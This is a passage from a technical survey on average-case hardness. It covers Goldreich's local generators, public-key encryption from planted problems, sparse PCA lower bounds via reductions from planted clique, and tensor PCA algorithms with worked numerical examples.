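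ChatGPT 6 Astra Ultra found the version with constant-size tuples, starting from earlier constructions by Hair and Sahai and by Błasiok and colleagues. The attack depends on the special hypergraph, so it doesn't apply to generators on random hypergraphs.

### Inversion by SAT solving

The subexponential algorithms of October 2026 apply directly to Goldreich's function. Each equation in the example rules out 16 of the 32 patterns of its five bits, so we can write it as 16 clauses of five literals without adding variables. As Brunner and colleagues note, the new algorithms are subexponential for every fixed clause width. Therefore, no predicate of constant size makes inversion take 2^(Ω(n)) steps, even when m = n.

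This changes little for superlinear stretch. Cryptographers already had subexponential distinguishers for all such local generators, and for the example at s = 1.4, guessing seed bits is much faster than the SAT algorithm. Assumptions that inversion takes 2^(n^c) steps for some constant c < 1 are also unaffected. Anthropic's algorithm, like OpenAI's, has no practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the same grid-based design improves on existing ones for general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables.

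### What the generator is for

One application is secure multiparty computation, in which several people compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. A generator whose output bits each take a constant number of steps to compute makes these protocols much more efficient. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* uses the generator to prove that a machine learning task is hard.

The best-known application is indistinguishability obfuscation. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour it started from. Hair and Sahai recall that cryptographers achieved this in 2021, after nearly a decade of proposing hardness assumptions that turned out to be false. The successful construction relies on several assumptions, including a local generator with n^(1+τ) output bits for some τ > 0. Known polynomial-time attacks on the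 example predicate start at n^1.5 output bits, which would leave plenty of room for such a τ.

### A hidden subgraph as a secret key

Two people who share a seed can use a generator to encrypt messages. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. Almost all known schemes rely on number theory, lattices or error-correcting codes, whose rich structure might also help an attacker. In *Public-Key Cryptography from Different Assumptions*, Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson (2010) built schemes from planted problems instead.

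In one of these schemes, the public key is the hypergraph of a Goldreich generator. The receiver picks q outputs at random and changes their tuples so that together they depend on only q/3 seed bits. The positions of these outputs are the secret key. The sender encrypts a 0 as the generator's output on a fresh random seed and a 1 as a string of uniformly random bits.

Suppose q = 60. The receiver looks only at the 60 chosen bits of the ciphertext, which depend on 20 seed bits if the sender encrypted a 0. The receiver tries all 2^20 (about a million) settings of those seed bits and checks whether any of them produces the observed pattern. A random 60-bit string matches one of the resulting patterns with probability at most 2^(−40).

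The security proof assumes that fast algorithms can't distinguish the altered hypergraph from a random one, and that the generator's output looks random when the hypergraph is random. Distinguishing them is a planted dense subgraph problem, because the altered hypergraph has 60 hyperedges within a set of 20 vertices. For the generator, Applebaum and colleagues used a predicate that takes the majority of three parities. If both assumptions hold, an attacker can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1.

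Decryption takes 2^(q/3) steps, so q can be at most of order log n. An attacker can therefore search for the hidden set in quasi-polynomial time. With n = 10,000 there are about 4 × 10^61 sets of 20 seed bits, too many to check, but the attacker's work grows much more slowly with n than cryptographers would like.

Another of their schemes uses only noisy 3-XOR, with on the order of n^1.4 equations and a noise rate of order n^(−0.2). The secret key is an even cover, a set of equations whose variables cancel, like those in Feige, Kim and Ofek's refutations at the same density. Without noise, the labels of these equations sum to 0 modulo 2. For n = 1,000,000, the cover has about n^0.2 ≈ 16 equations. At a noise rate of 1/160, their labels sum to 1 about 9% of the time, compared with half the time for random labels. The noise has to be this low because each label in the cover makes an error in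 the sum more likely.

### Two conjectures that work together

Applebaum and colleagues also asked whether such a scheme could be based on planted clique, but their reduction from it worked only for graphs with far fewer edges than those in the standard version. In *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography*, first presented in 2025, Ghosal, Hair, Jain and Sahai based a scheme on the standard version together with a second conjecture.

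Their planted clique conjecture is that, for some constants α between 0 and 1 and δ between 0 and 1/2, no algorithm of size n^(O((log n)^α)) distinguishes G(n, 1/2) from G(n, 1/2, n^δ) with advantage above 1/3. Both constants may be as small as 0.001.

The second conjecture concerns noisy k-LIN, the sparse linear equations from the previous section, modulo a prime p of size n^(Ω(1)). Each equation has k variables, where k is at least of order log n, and random nonzero coefficients. The equations must expand, meaning that every group of at most t = 2^((log n)^α) equations contains at least γk different variables per equation, for a constant γ above 1/2. With k = 20 and γ = 0.75, for example, any 100 equations contain at least 1,500 different variables. Those equations have only 2,000 places for variables, so some variable appears just once and the equations can't cancel. The conjecture is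 that for every such system, no polynomial-time algorithm distinguishes noisy labels from random ones with more than a small constant advantage. The noise rate is (log n)^(−c), where c can be any positive constant.

The public key is a set of equations built from a graph G with a planted clique. The receiver turns G into a sparser graph H:

1. List all sets of ℓ vertices of G, where ℓ is (log n)^α.
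2. Keep each set with a very small probability. The sets that remain are the vertices of H.
3. Join two of them if their union is a clique in G.

With ℓ = 3, two disjoint sets are joined by chance only if all 15 pairs among their six vertices are edges, which has probability 1/32,768. Sets inside the planted clique are always joined, so H is much sparser than the original graph but still contains a large clique. Step 2 must discard most of the sets because a random graph with 10,000 vertices contains natural cliques of 21 vertices, and the 1,330 triples inside one of them would otherwise form a large clique in H. The planted clique contains enough sets that many survive.

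Since ℓ grows with n, H has slightly more than polynomially many vertices, so the clique conjecture has to rule out algorithms that run in slightly more than polynomial time.

The receiver then turns H into equations. In a simplified version, every edge of H gets its own block of variables, and every triangle gives one equation in a few random variables from the blocks of its three edges. (The real construction replaces triangles with larger cliques of some constant size, at least five.) If G has no planted clique, small parts of H have few edges for their number of vertices. A triangle in a small group can then share one of its edges with many other triangles, but rarely two of its edges, so most of the variables hardly overlap and the system expands.

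Inside the planted clique, by contrast, the equations outnumber the unknowns. Any 70 vertices of the clique in H form 54,740 triangles, each giving one equation, but only 2,415 edges, each with a block of 20 variables. This gives 54,740 equations in 48,300 unknowns. The receiver decrypts by running Gaussian elimination on these equations alone. Noisy labels have a solution if none of the 54,740 is wrong, which has a probability of about 95% at a noise rate of one in a million. Random labels have a solution with probability at most p^(−6,440).

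### Why neither conjecture is known to be enough

Planted clique alone hides a secret in the public key, but nobody knows how to use the graph to encrypt a message that only someone who knows the clique can read. Noisy k-LIN gives a way to encrypt messages, but if the equations really expand, no known extra information would let a receiver decrypt them at this noise rate.

This scheme differs from the 2010 scheme based on 3-XOR alone in its noise rate. When the rate is below about (log n)/t, a small group of dependent equations can serve as a secret key. Above that level, Ghosal and colleagues know of no attack, even by someone with unlimited time to study the equations in advance, and hence of no key. The noise in their scheme is far above this level for an expanding system. The receiver can decrypt only because the published system does not expand, which fast algorithms can't detect if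 the clique conjecture holds.

The k-LIN conjecture looks like the more likely of the two to fail, since it assumes hardness for every expanding system. Błasiok and colleagues call their easily solved expanding systems cautionary evidence against assumptions of this type, but their counterexample works modulo 2 and doesn't cover large primes or the scheme's particular systems. The scheme needs hardness only for the systems it generates, which contain a lot of fresh randomness.

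### Easy instances as secret keys

Hair and Sahai use their easy expanders to build new encryption schemes. The receiver hides one of these expanders among a much larger number of random tuples. A fast test can recognise the generator's output on the expander. The sender encrypts as in the 2010 scheme, and the receiver decrypts by running the test on the hidden positions.

Because the test takes polynomial time, the hidden part can have polynomially many outputs instead of about log n, so searching for it no longer takes only quasi-polynomial time. Hair and Sahai conjecture that breaking the scheme takes e^(n^c) steps for some constant c > 0. They also give a version based on noisy k-XOR with a constant noise rate.

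Both versions need a new conjecture that fast algorithms can't detect the planted hypergraph, even if they are given its structure. Hair and Sahai proved that polynomials of degree up to n^(1−ε) in the hyperedges can't detect it, where n is the number of vertices in the planted part. They also ruled out several attacks that cryptanalysts use against codes disguised as random ones. But the bound on polynomials is weaker evidence than the same bound for planted clique, because the hidden object here is an algebraic code, and the low-degree conjecture failed because of hidden codes of this kind.

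## Sparse principal components and the reduction from planted clique

Statisticians use the planted clique conjecture to argue that statistical-computational gaps exist in their field, much as cryptographers use it to argue that a scheme is secure. The standard example in statistics is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA).

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a data set varies most. In a study that measures 10,000 genes, that direction is easier to interpret if it involves only 20 of them. In the usual model, called the spiked covariance model, a hidden unit vector v in d dimensions has only k nonzero entries, each 1/√k or −1/√k. The data are n independent Gaussian samples with variance 1 + θ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Under the null distribution, the variance is 1 in every direction.

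### How strong the signal has to be

The table gives the smallest θ at which each approach works, up to constant factors and with natural logarithms.

| Approach | Signal needed | With d = n = 10,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | √(k log d / n) | 0.14 |
| Fast methods that use sparsity | k√(log d / n) | 0.61 |
| Ordinary PCA | √(d/n) | 1 |

Exhaustive search goes through every set of k coordinates and finds the direction within each set along which the samples vary most. In the example there are about 4 × 10^61 sets. With that many sets, pure noise produces a sample variance of about 1 + √(k log d / n) in at least one of them, so the search can't distinguish a θ below about √(k log d / n) from noise. No other method can do much better, so this value is also the statistical threshold.

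Ordinary PCA ignores sparsity and computes the leading eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix. When d = n, noise alone gives this matrix eigenvalues of up to 4, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019), in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*, describe a sharp transition at θ = 1. For θ up to 1, the largest eigenvalue stays at 4 and the leading eigenvector contains almost no information about v. At θ = 2, the largest eigenvalue is 4.5, and the squared correlation between its eigenvector and v is 1/2.

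Ignoring logarithms, the methods that use sparsity work with a weaker signal than ordinary PCA needs when k is below √d, which is 100 in the example. For larger k, the best known fast method does not use sparsity.

### Fast methods that use sparsity

Diagonal thresholding picks the coordinates with the largest sample variances. Each of the k planted coordinates has variance 1 + θ/k. In the example with θ = 0.61, that is 1.03, and the standard deviation of a sample variance is 0.014. A typical planted coordinate is about two standard deviations above average, but so are about 160 ordinary ones. For a typical planted coordinate to rank above all the ordinary ones, θ must be about 1.1, so at this size the method is no better than ordinary PCA. With k = 5, a θ of about 0.27 would be enough.

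Covariance thresholding also uses the off-diagonal entries. The sample covariance averages 0.03 or −0.03 for two planted coordinates and 0 for other pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The method sets every entry smaller than a cutoff in absolute value to zero, shrinks the others toward zero by the cutoff, and computes the leading eigenvector. With a cutoff of 0.03, about half of the 190 planted pairs stay nonzero, but only 0.27% of the other pairs do. The remaining noise has eigenvalues up to roughly 0.04, while the planted block has an eigenvalue of about 0.08, so the method finds the hidden direction at θ = 0.61, where diagonal thresholding and ordinary PCA both fail. For constant θ and n of order d, it works for k up to order √n, whereas diagonal thresholding works only up to order √(n/log n).

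A semidefinite program gives another fast test. Exhaustive search maximises uᵀSu over k-sparse unit vectors u, where S is the sample covariance matrix. The matrix Z = uuᵀ has trace 1, no negative eigenvalues, and entries whose absolute values sum to at most k. The relaxation maximises the trace of SZ over all matrices Z with these properties, including those that don't come from a single vector. Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, proved that the test works once θ reaches a constant times k√(log d / n), though their constant is too large for the theorem to cover the example.

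Semidefinite programs are slow, but they still work under some changes to the model that break simpler methods. Suppose the hidden direction has variance 1 spread over 20 coordinates, the other directions within those coordinates have almost no variance, and one outside coordinate has variance 0.9. Each planted coordinate then has a variance of about 0.05, so diagonal thresholding picks the outside coordinate first, even though the hidden direction has the greatest variance. *Combinatorial Sparse PCA Beyond the Spiked Identity Model* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) gives counterexamples of this kind for diagonal and covariance thresholding.

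They also found a fast method that works whenever v is sparse and every direction perpendicular to v has clearly less variance. It starts from a single coordinate, repeatedly multiplies by the sample covariance matrix, and keeps only the roughly k² largest entries after each step. It tries every coordinate as a starting point and returns the candidate with the highest sample variance. One of these starting points is the coordinate where v is largest, which is correlated enough with v for the iteration to converge. The method needs on the order of k² log k · log d samples, only a factor of log k more than the apparent minimum for fast algorithms. It takes about nd² steps, or 10^12 in the example, while general solvers for the semidefinite program need at least d^4.5, or 10^18.

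### Between fast and exhaustive search

An algorithm with more time can find weaker signals. Ding and colleagues search over sets of ℓ coordinates, where ℓ is between 1 and k. For each set and each choice of signs, the algorithm adds up the signed coordinates and measures how much the sum varies across the samples. It then uses the best set to find the rest of the support, because the other planted coordinates are correlated with that set's sum.

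Among ℓ planted coordinates, the roughly ℓ² covariances together contribute about ℓ²θ/k to the variance of the sum. The largest chance deviation over all sets is of order ℓ√(ℓ log d / n). The signal is larger when

θ > (k/√ℓ) · √(log d / n), up to a constant.

This is diagonal thresholding when ℓ = 1 and exhaustive search when ℓ = k. In the example, ℓ = 4 halves the required signal from 0.61 to 0.30 but means trying about 3 × 10^15 signed sets.

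When θ is a constant below the ordinary PCA threshold and n is of order d, the running time is about e^(k²/n), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. With d = n = 1,000,000 and k = 10,000, the exponent is 100, compared with 10,000 for exhaustive search. The low-degree advantage stays bounded up to the corresponding degree, which suggests that no algorithm is much faster.

### Turning a graph into samples

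A reduction from planted clique gives a different kind of evidence. It has to turn a purely random graph into n samples of pure noise, and a graph with a planted clique into n samples with extra variance in a sparse direction, in both cases up to a small total variation distance. It has to treat both kinds of graph the same way, because it can't tell which one it received. If the reduction has several steps, their errors add up.

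Berthet and Rigollet gave the first reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA, and Wein credits them with revealing the statistical-computational gap. Suppose a graph has 40,000 vertices and may contain a planted clique of 200.

1. Choose 10,000 vertices at random as samples and 20,000 others as coordinates, and keep only the edges between the two groups.
2. Add 10,000 new coordinates, decide their edges by coin flips, and shuffle all the labels. There are now 30,000 coordinates.
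3. For each sample, write +1 for every coordinate it is joined to and −1 for every other one.
4. Flip all the signs in a sample with probability 1/2, independently for each sample.

If the graph is purely random, every entry is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the variance is 1 in every direction. If there is a clique, about 50 of the samples and 100 of the coordinates belong to it, and in each of those samples the planted coordinates all have the same sign. Let v be the unit vector with equal entries on these coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The squared projection onto v is 100 for the planted samples and averages 1 for the others, so the average over all samples is about 1.5 and θ is about 0.5. Without the sign flips in step 4, the planted coordinates would also have a positive mean, which the model doesn't allow.

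The samples are not quite independent, since each one that belongs to the clique leaves fewer clique vertices for the rest. Berthet and Rigollet bound the resulting error by 8 times the number of samples divided by the number of coordinates taken from the graph. Keeping this bound below 1% requires 800 such coordinates per sample, far more than in this example.

If the clique size is close to the square root of the number of vertices, a fraction of about 1/√n of the samples is planted, and each adds about k to the sum of squared projections. This makes θ about k/√n, which matches the signal strength the semidefinite test needs, up to a logarithmic factor. Under the planted clique conjecture, no polynomial-time test works at θ = √(k^α/n) for any α below 2, if k is at least a small power of n. A polynomial-time test therefore needs a signal about √k times stronger than a test with no limit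 on computation.

### Why the data are not Gaussian

The output of this reduction is far from Gaussian. Every entry is +1 or −1, and the signal comes from a few samples in which many coordinates agree, whereas in the spiked covariance model every sample contains a little of the signal. A test designed for Gaussian data might fail on the reduction's output and so give no information about the clique.

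Berthet and Rigollet dealt with this by requiring the test to work for a broader class of distributions. The class includes every null distribution whose sample variance in any fixed direction stays about as close to 1 as it would for Gaussian data, and every planted distribution whose sample variance along some sparse direction rarely falls far below 1 + θ. They argue that a useful test should be robust in this way, and their semidefinite test works for the whole class, so the upper and lower bounds concern the same task. But the result leaves open whether the task is hard for Gaussian data alone.

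In *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2014) proved a similar bound for estimating v. They assumed only that finding the whole clique is hard, which is weaker than assuming that detecting it is hard. Hirahara and Shimizu have since shown that the two forms of the conjecture are equivalent, which makes this difference less important.

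### Reaching the Gaussian model

To get Gaussian data, a reduction can replace each pair of vertices with a real number. For an edge, the reduction draws the number from a Gaussian with mean 0.1 and variance 1. For a non-edge, it draws from the density that, mixed in equal parts with this Gaussian, gives a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Pairs inside the clique are always edges, so their numbers have mean 0.1, while other pairs are edges half the time, so their numbers have mean 0. The rule does not depend on where the clique is. The density for non-edges would have to be negative above about 7, so the reduction cuts it off there, which makes almost no difference because Gaussian numbers that large are so rare.

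The resulting matrix still has its signal in a small block of rows and columns, while in sparse PCA every row is a sample with some signal. *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* spreads the signal over all the rows with a random rotation. This gives exactly the Gaussian model, but it discards the information about which rows were planted. For k below √n, the reduction only shows hardness up to a θ of about k²/n. In the example with k = 20, this is 0.04, below the statistical threshold, so the result is uninformative there.

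Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, avoided this loss by turning the graph into a sample covariance matrix, which has a planted block of rows and columns just as the clique does. They proceed roughly as follows:

1. Make several copies of the graph with the same hidden set, independent randomness and a slightly weaker signal.
2. Fill in the diagonal. A graph has no edges from a vertex to itself, but the planted diagonal entries of a covariance matrix are larger than the rest. Brennan and Bresler hide the new entries by placing the matrix at random positions inside a larger one.
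3. Replace the entries with Gaussian numbers and combine the copies into a matrix distributed like a sample covariance matrix.
4. Multiply the square root of this matrix by d random orthonormal rows of length n. The columns of the product are n samples with the right distribution, because the covariance matrix of Gaussian samples determines them up to a random rotation.
5. Add coordinates of pure noise until the data have the required dimension.

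Step 3 is difficult because the entries of a sample covariance matrix depend on each other. Without a planted direction, this dependence becomes negligible when the number of samples is much larger than the cube of the dimension. A planted direction leaves some dependence, and the extra copies from step 1 supply the terms that cause it.

The planted entries of the graph's matrix have a mean of constant size relative to the noise, up to logarithms. In a sample covariance matrix, the planted entries average θ/k and the noise is of order 1/√n. These are of the same order when θ is about k/√n, which is the threshold of the known fast methods.

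This relationship doesn't depend on how large the hard cliques are. Suppose planted clique is hard only for cliques of up to N^α vertices in a graph with N vertices, where α is any constant between 0 and 1/2. The bound for sparse PCA still matches the known algorithms, up to logarithmic factors, as long as k is below n^(α/3) and d^α. So a fast algorithm for cliques of size N^0.3 would refute the planted clique conjecture without closing the gap for very sparse directions. An algorithm for sparse PCA that improved noticeably on k/√n in this range would find cliques smaller than any fixed power of N.

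The range is narrow, however. Even with α = 1/2, k can be at most about n^(1/6), which is 100 for n = 10^12 and less than 5 for n = 10,000. Brennan and Bresler's other reduction covers all sparsities when n and d are of the same order, but it assumes the full conjecture and uses a version of the model in which the number of nonzero entries and the signal strength vary slightly.

### Cliques with a partly known position

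For some target problems, an ordinary planted clique is too irregular a starting point. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) instead starts from versions that leak information about where the clique is. In one version, the solver knows a partition of the vertices into k equal groups, each containing exactly one clique vertex.

With 10,000 vertices and a clique of 50, each group has 200 vertices. The leak reduces the number of possible positions from about 10^135 to about 10^115, still far too many to search. It also lets a reduction treat each group as a block with exactly one planted entry and apply a rotation that turns this entry, wherever it is in the block, into a prescribed pattern. An ordinary clique has no vertices in some groups and several in others, which would give those blocks the wrong distribution.

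This approach extends the network of reductions to problems such as robust sparse regression and tensor PCA. The results need the stronger assumption that planted clique stays hard despite the leak. This assumption doesn't follow from the usual conjecture, because an algorithm could exploit the groups.

### Reductions compared with lower bounds for restricted algorithms

A reduction applies to every fast algorithm, including algebraic methods and methods not yet invented. Bresler and Harbuzova (2025), in *Computational Equivalence of Spiked Covariance and Spiked Wigner Models via Gram-Schmidt Perturbation*, point out that without reductions, researchers have to analyse every problem again when a new class of algorithms becomes important. For example, the sum-of-squares bound for sparse PCA came five years after the one for the closely related spiked Wigner model. In that model, the solver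 sees λuuᵀ plus a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian noise, where u is a hidden sparse unit vector.

But the conclusion depends on the planted clique conjecture, which low-degree and sum-of-squares bounds do not require. A reduction from planted clique also can't show that sparse PCA takes more than quasi-polynomial time, because exhaustive search already finds planted cliques in that time. The prediction of e^(k²/n) steps therefore depends on low-degree polynomials alone.

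Low-degree bounds and reductions from planted clique agree where researchers have compared them. Choi and colleagues note that their low-degree threshold for a clique hidden in Gaussian measurements matches the one Ma and Wu derived from planted clique in 2015.

### Reductions in both directions

Most of these reductions go only one way, so they show that sparse PCA is at least as hard as planted clique but not the reverse. Two-way reductions would sort statistical problems into classes of equal difficulty, as NP-completeness does for worst-case problems. Bresler and Harbuzova proved the first equivalence of this kind between two widely studied statistical models, sparse PCA and the sparse spiked Wigner model. The signal strengths of the two models are related by λ = θ√n.

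The new part is the reduction from sparse PCA to the Wigner model, which must remove the dependence between covariance entries while preserving the signal. The reduction splits the data into two copies with the same signal and independent noise. It uses Gram–Schmidt to turn the d columns of one copy into perpendicular unit vectors, then takes the inner product of each with every column of the other copy. If the data are pure noise, these inner products are exactly independent Gaussians. Bresler and Harbuzova proved that the procedure leaves a planted signal almost unchanged, even though Gram–Schmidt adjusts each column using all the earlier ones.

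The matrix still contains an unwanted term that fills whole rows instead of only the planted block. To remove it, the reduction makes two such matrices, transposes one, multiplies them entry by entry and keeps only the signs. If either factor has mean zero, the sign of the product is equally likely to be positive or negative, so only entries whose row and column are both planted keep a signal. The last steps clean up these signs and turn them back into Gaussian numbers.

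The two models are equivalent throughout the hard range when n is much larger than d³. When n is of order d, if either model is hard at its computational threshold, so is the other. For n between these two sizes, the known reductions to sparse PCA reach the apparent threshold only for k up to about n^(1/6). Where the models are equivalent, a faster algorithm for one gives a faster algorithm for the other, even if both take more than polynomial time. *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA* (2026) has since used the same reduction as a building block for problems whose data form a tensor instead of a matrix.

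## Tensor principal components and their signal-strength gap

A tensor is an array of numbers with any fixed number of indices, called its order, so a matrix is a tensor of order 2. Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, introduced the standard planted problem for higher orders. The maker picks a random unit vector v with n entries, and the solver sees the order-p tensor

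Y = λ · v^(⊗p) + G.

The entry of v^(⊗p) at position (i₁, …, i_p) is the product of the entries i₁, …, i_p of v, and the entries of G are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Under the null distribution, λ is 0. The task is to recover v, up to its sign if p is even. (Some papers use symmetric noise or a hidden vector of length √n. The thresholds below are converted to this scale and hold up to constant factors.)

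For example, let p = 3 and n = 10,000, and let every entry of v be 0.01 or −0.01. The tensor then has 10^12 entries, and a signal of λ = 1,000 shifts each of them up or down by only 0.001.

### Three thresholds

The table gives the signal λ that each approach needs, with examples for n = 10,000.

| Approach | Any order p | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | √n | 100 | 100 | 100 |
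| Best known fast methods | n^(p/4) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Power iteration and message passing from a random start | n^((p−1)/2) | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

Exhaustive search looks for the unit vector u that best fits the tensor. For p = 3, the fit is the sum of Y_ijk · u_i u_j u_k over all positions. The planted vector v has a fit of about λ. In pure noise, the fit of any fixed u is Gaussian with variance 1, but the number of clearly different directions is exponential in n, so the best fit among them is of order √n. Using Montanari and Richard's constants, this best fit is about 166 for p = 3 and n = 10,000. They also proved that no method can estimate v accurately when λ is below a small constant times √n.

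For matrices, the statistical and computational thresholds for signal strength have the same order. As in the spectral method for planted clique, the signal starts to show at a strength of √n, half the largest singular value of the noise. For p = 3, the gap between √n and n^(3/4) is a factor of 10 at n = 10,000 and a factor of 1,000 at n = 10^12.

### Unfolding

The simplest method that reaches n^(3/4) for p = 3 is to unfold the tensor into an n × n² matrix M, whose entry in row i and column (j, k) is Y_ijk. The signal becomes λ times the outer product of two unit vectors, v and the vector with entries v_j v_k. The solver then computes the leading left singular vector of M, which has n entries.

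This seems to need a much stronger signal, because for n = 10,000 the noise part of M has singular values around 10,000, and a signal of 1,000 looks negligible next to them. Montanari and Richard compare the signal with the largest of these values, so for p = 3 their proof only covers λ of order n.

But the singular values of the noise all lie between about 9,900 and 10,100, because the matrix has so many more columns than rows. Multiplying M by its transpose gives an n × n matrix whose noise eigenvalues lie within 2n^(3/2), or two million, of 100 million. The 100 million is the same in every direction, so it doesn't hide the signal, which adds λ² in the direction of v. As in the matrix case, the signal stands out once λ² exceeds half the maximum deviation of the noise eigenvalues, which means λ² > n^(3/2), or λ > n^(3/4) = 1,000.

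At λ = 1,200, the squared correlation between the short singular vector and v is about 0.51. The long singular vector, with n² entries, is still almost pure noise.

Montanari and Richard conjectured the n^(3/4) threshold and supported it with simulations. Hopkins, Shi and Steurer proved it in 2015. For even order p, Montanari and Richard proved that unfolding into a square matrix has a sharp threshold at n^(p/4). *A Random Matrix Analysis of Symmetric Tensor Unfolding* (2026) points out that this proof assumes independent noise entries. The noise in the original model is symmetric, so the same random number appears at several positions and the standard theorems don't apply.

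### Why a random start fails

Power iteration starts from a guess u and repeatedly replaces it with the vector Y{u}, whose i-th entry is the sum of Y_ijk · u_j u_k over all j and k, rescaled to length 1. If u has correlation m with v, then

Y{u} = λm² · v + noise of length about √n.

The new correlation is therefore about λm²/√n, which is larger than m only if m > √n/λ. A random unit vector has a correlation of about 1/√n with v, so an iteration that starts from one needs λ to be about n. At n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the starting guess needs a correlation above 0.1, but a random one has about 0.01.

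For a matrix, the signal term is λm instead of λm², so each step multiplies the correlation by λ/√n, however small the correlation is. If this factor is 1.5, a correlation of 0.01 grows to a constant size in about a dozen steps.

Approximate message passing improves on power iteration by subtracting a correction for earlier rounds' use of the same data. For many matrix problems, it achieves the best possible correlation with the hidden vector v. For tensors, however, it has trouble when the starting point is only weakly correlated with v, as power iteration does. Montanari and Richard showed that when λ is a constant multiple of √n, its estimates stay essentially uncorrelated with v for any fixed number of rounds.

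Message passing works well when it starts from a vector sufficiently correlated with the planted one. In one scaling of the noise, for p = 3 and λ = 2.5√n, a correlation just above 0.45 is enough. Message passing can therefore refine a rough estimate at signal strengths far below n^(3/4), where no known fast method can produce one.

One remedy is to start power iteration from the output of unfolding. An even simpler starting point for p = 3 is the average of Y{u} over all directions u, whose i-th entry is the sum of Y_ijj over j, divided by n. At n = 10,000 and λ = 1,000, the signal has length about 0.1 both in Y{u} for a single random u and in the average, but the noise has length 100 in Y{u} and only 1 in the average. The average therefore has a correlation of about 0.1 with v, which is the correlation power iteration needs.

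*Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA* shows that a local random walk can find this average by itself. The algorithm runs the walk at a high temperature, where the data influence it only slightly, and averages its positions. The algorithm then starts a second, colder walk from that average. For odd p this recovers v once λ reaches a constant times n^(p/4), and for even p the algorithm uses averages of products of coordinates instead. The proof requires the first walk to run for time about n^6 when p = 3, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. It remains open whether a walk at one fixed temperature fails from a random start, since the known lower bounds only cover starting points that depend on the noise.

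### The Kikuchi hierarchy

For tensors, the sum-of-squares hierarchy succeeds with a much weaker signal than message passing needs. This was awkward for statistical physics, where researchers often treated the point at which message passing fails as the limit for all fast algorithms. Wein, El Alaoui and Moore (2019), in *The Kikuchi Hierarchy and Tensor PCA*, traced the difference to how much information each method stores.

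Power iteration and message passing store one number per coordinate. Unfolding can also be written as message passing, but it stores a number for each pair as well. It alternates between two steps:

- w_jk becomes the sum of Y_ijk · u_i over i;
- u_i becomes the sum of Y_ijk · w_jk over j and k.

Tensor power iteration sets w_jk = u_j u_k, which squares the already tiny correlation between u and the planted vector. Unfolding does not constrain w this way, so the updates of u and w are both linear and a weak correlation can grow as it does for a matrix.

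Wein and colleagues extended this to sets of ℓ coordinates, for a hidden vector whose entries differ only in sign. For each set, the algorithm stores an estimate of the product of the hidden entries' signs. Each round multiplies the vector of these estimates by the Kikuchi matrix from the section on refutation, with tensor entries in place of the signs of the equations. To recover individual signs, the algorithm compares the estimates for sets that differ only by swapping coordinate i for coordinate j, which gives an estimate of whether the signs at i and j agree.

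Ordinary message passing is a heuristic for minimising the Bethe free energy, an approximate free energy that depends on beliefs about single variables and pairs. Kikuchi's approximations also include beliefs about larger groups of variables. For even p, level ℓ = p/2 already reaches the n^(p/4) threshold of sum-of-squares, up to a logarithmic factor. If the matrix included sets of every size, its leading eigenvector would give the exact maximum-likelihood answer, but the matrix would have 2^n rows.

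Wein notes in his survey that the approach has so far worked only for tensor PCA and a few related problems, such as refuting random formulas. It does not extend easily to planted clique, because that problem has no obvious uninformative set of beliefs to start from.

### Exchanging time for signal

With sets of size ℓ, the Kikuchi method takes n^(O(ℓ)) steps and needs a signal of about

λ = n^(p/4) / ℓ^((p−2)/4).

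For p = 3 this is n^(3/4)/ℓ^(1/4), which falls to the statistical threshold of √n when ℓ reaches n. Lowering the required signal takes much more computation. At n = 10,000, halving the required signal from 1,000 to 500 takes ℓ = 16, ignoring constants, and there are about 5 × 10^50 sets of that size. For p = 2 the exponent of ℓ is 0, so larger sets don't help.

The original analysis had an extra factor of √(log n), which left open whether a larger polynomial running time helps at all. At n = 10,000 this factor is about 3, so for p = 3 it cancels the gain from every ℓ up to about 85. As n grows, it outweighs the gain from any constant ℓ. *Smooth Trade-off for Tensor PCA via Sharp Bounds for Kikuchi Matrices* (Kothari and Xu, 2025) removed the factor for both even and odd orders. The proof is difficult because the matrix's roughly n^(2ℓ) entries come from only about n^p independent random numbers,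 so they depend strongly on each other. The result also supports the quartic quantum speedup described earlier, which matters for tensor PCA only if higher levels lower the signal needed.

Li (2025), in *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA*, reached the same conclusion by counting patterns, much as Kunisky and Mao counted trees to find cliques. Each pattern is a connected hypergraph in which every vertex belongs to exactly two hyperedges. The algorithm multiplies the tensor entries at the hyperedges, so each vertex's hidden sign appears twice in the product and cancels. The signal's contribution therefore always has the same sign. A pattern with e hyperedges has a signal-to-noise ratio of about (λ/n^(p/4))^e, which shrinks as e grows when λ is below n^(p/4).

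For matrices, the only such patterns are cycles, one for each length. For p ≥ 3, the number of patterns grows faster than exponentially with their size, so using enough of them can compensate for a signal weaker by any constant factor. Li chose a family of patterns whose counts are not too correlated and can be computed in polynomial time by colour-coding. As λ falls, the family has to become richer and the exponent of the running time rises.

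For p ≥ 3, there is no sharp threshold for polynomial-time algorithms. For any constant c > 0, some algorithm succeeds at λ = c · n^(p/4) in polynomial time, with an exponent that depends on c. The same is true of planted clique at clique size c√n.

### Lower bounds inside the gap

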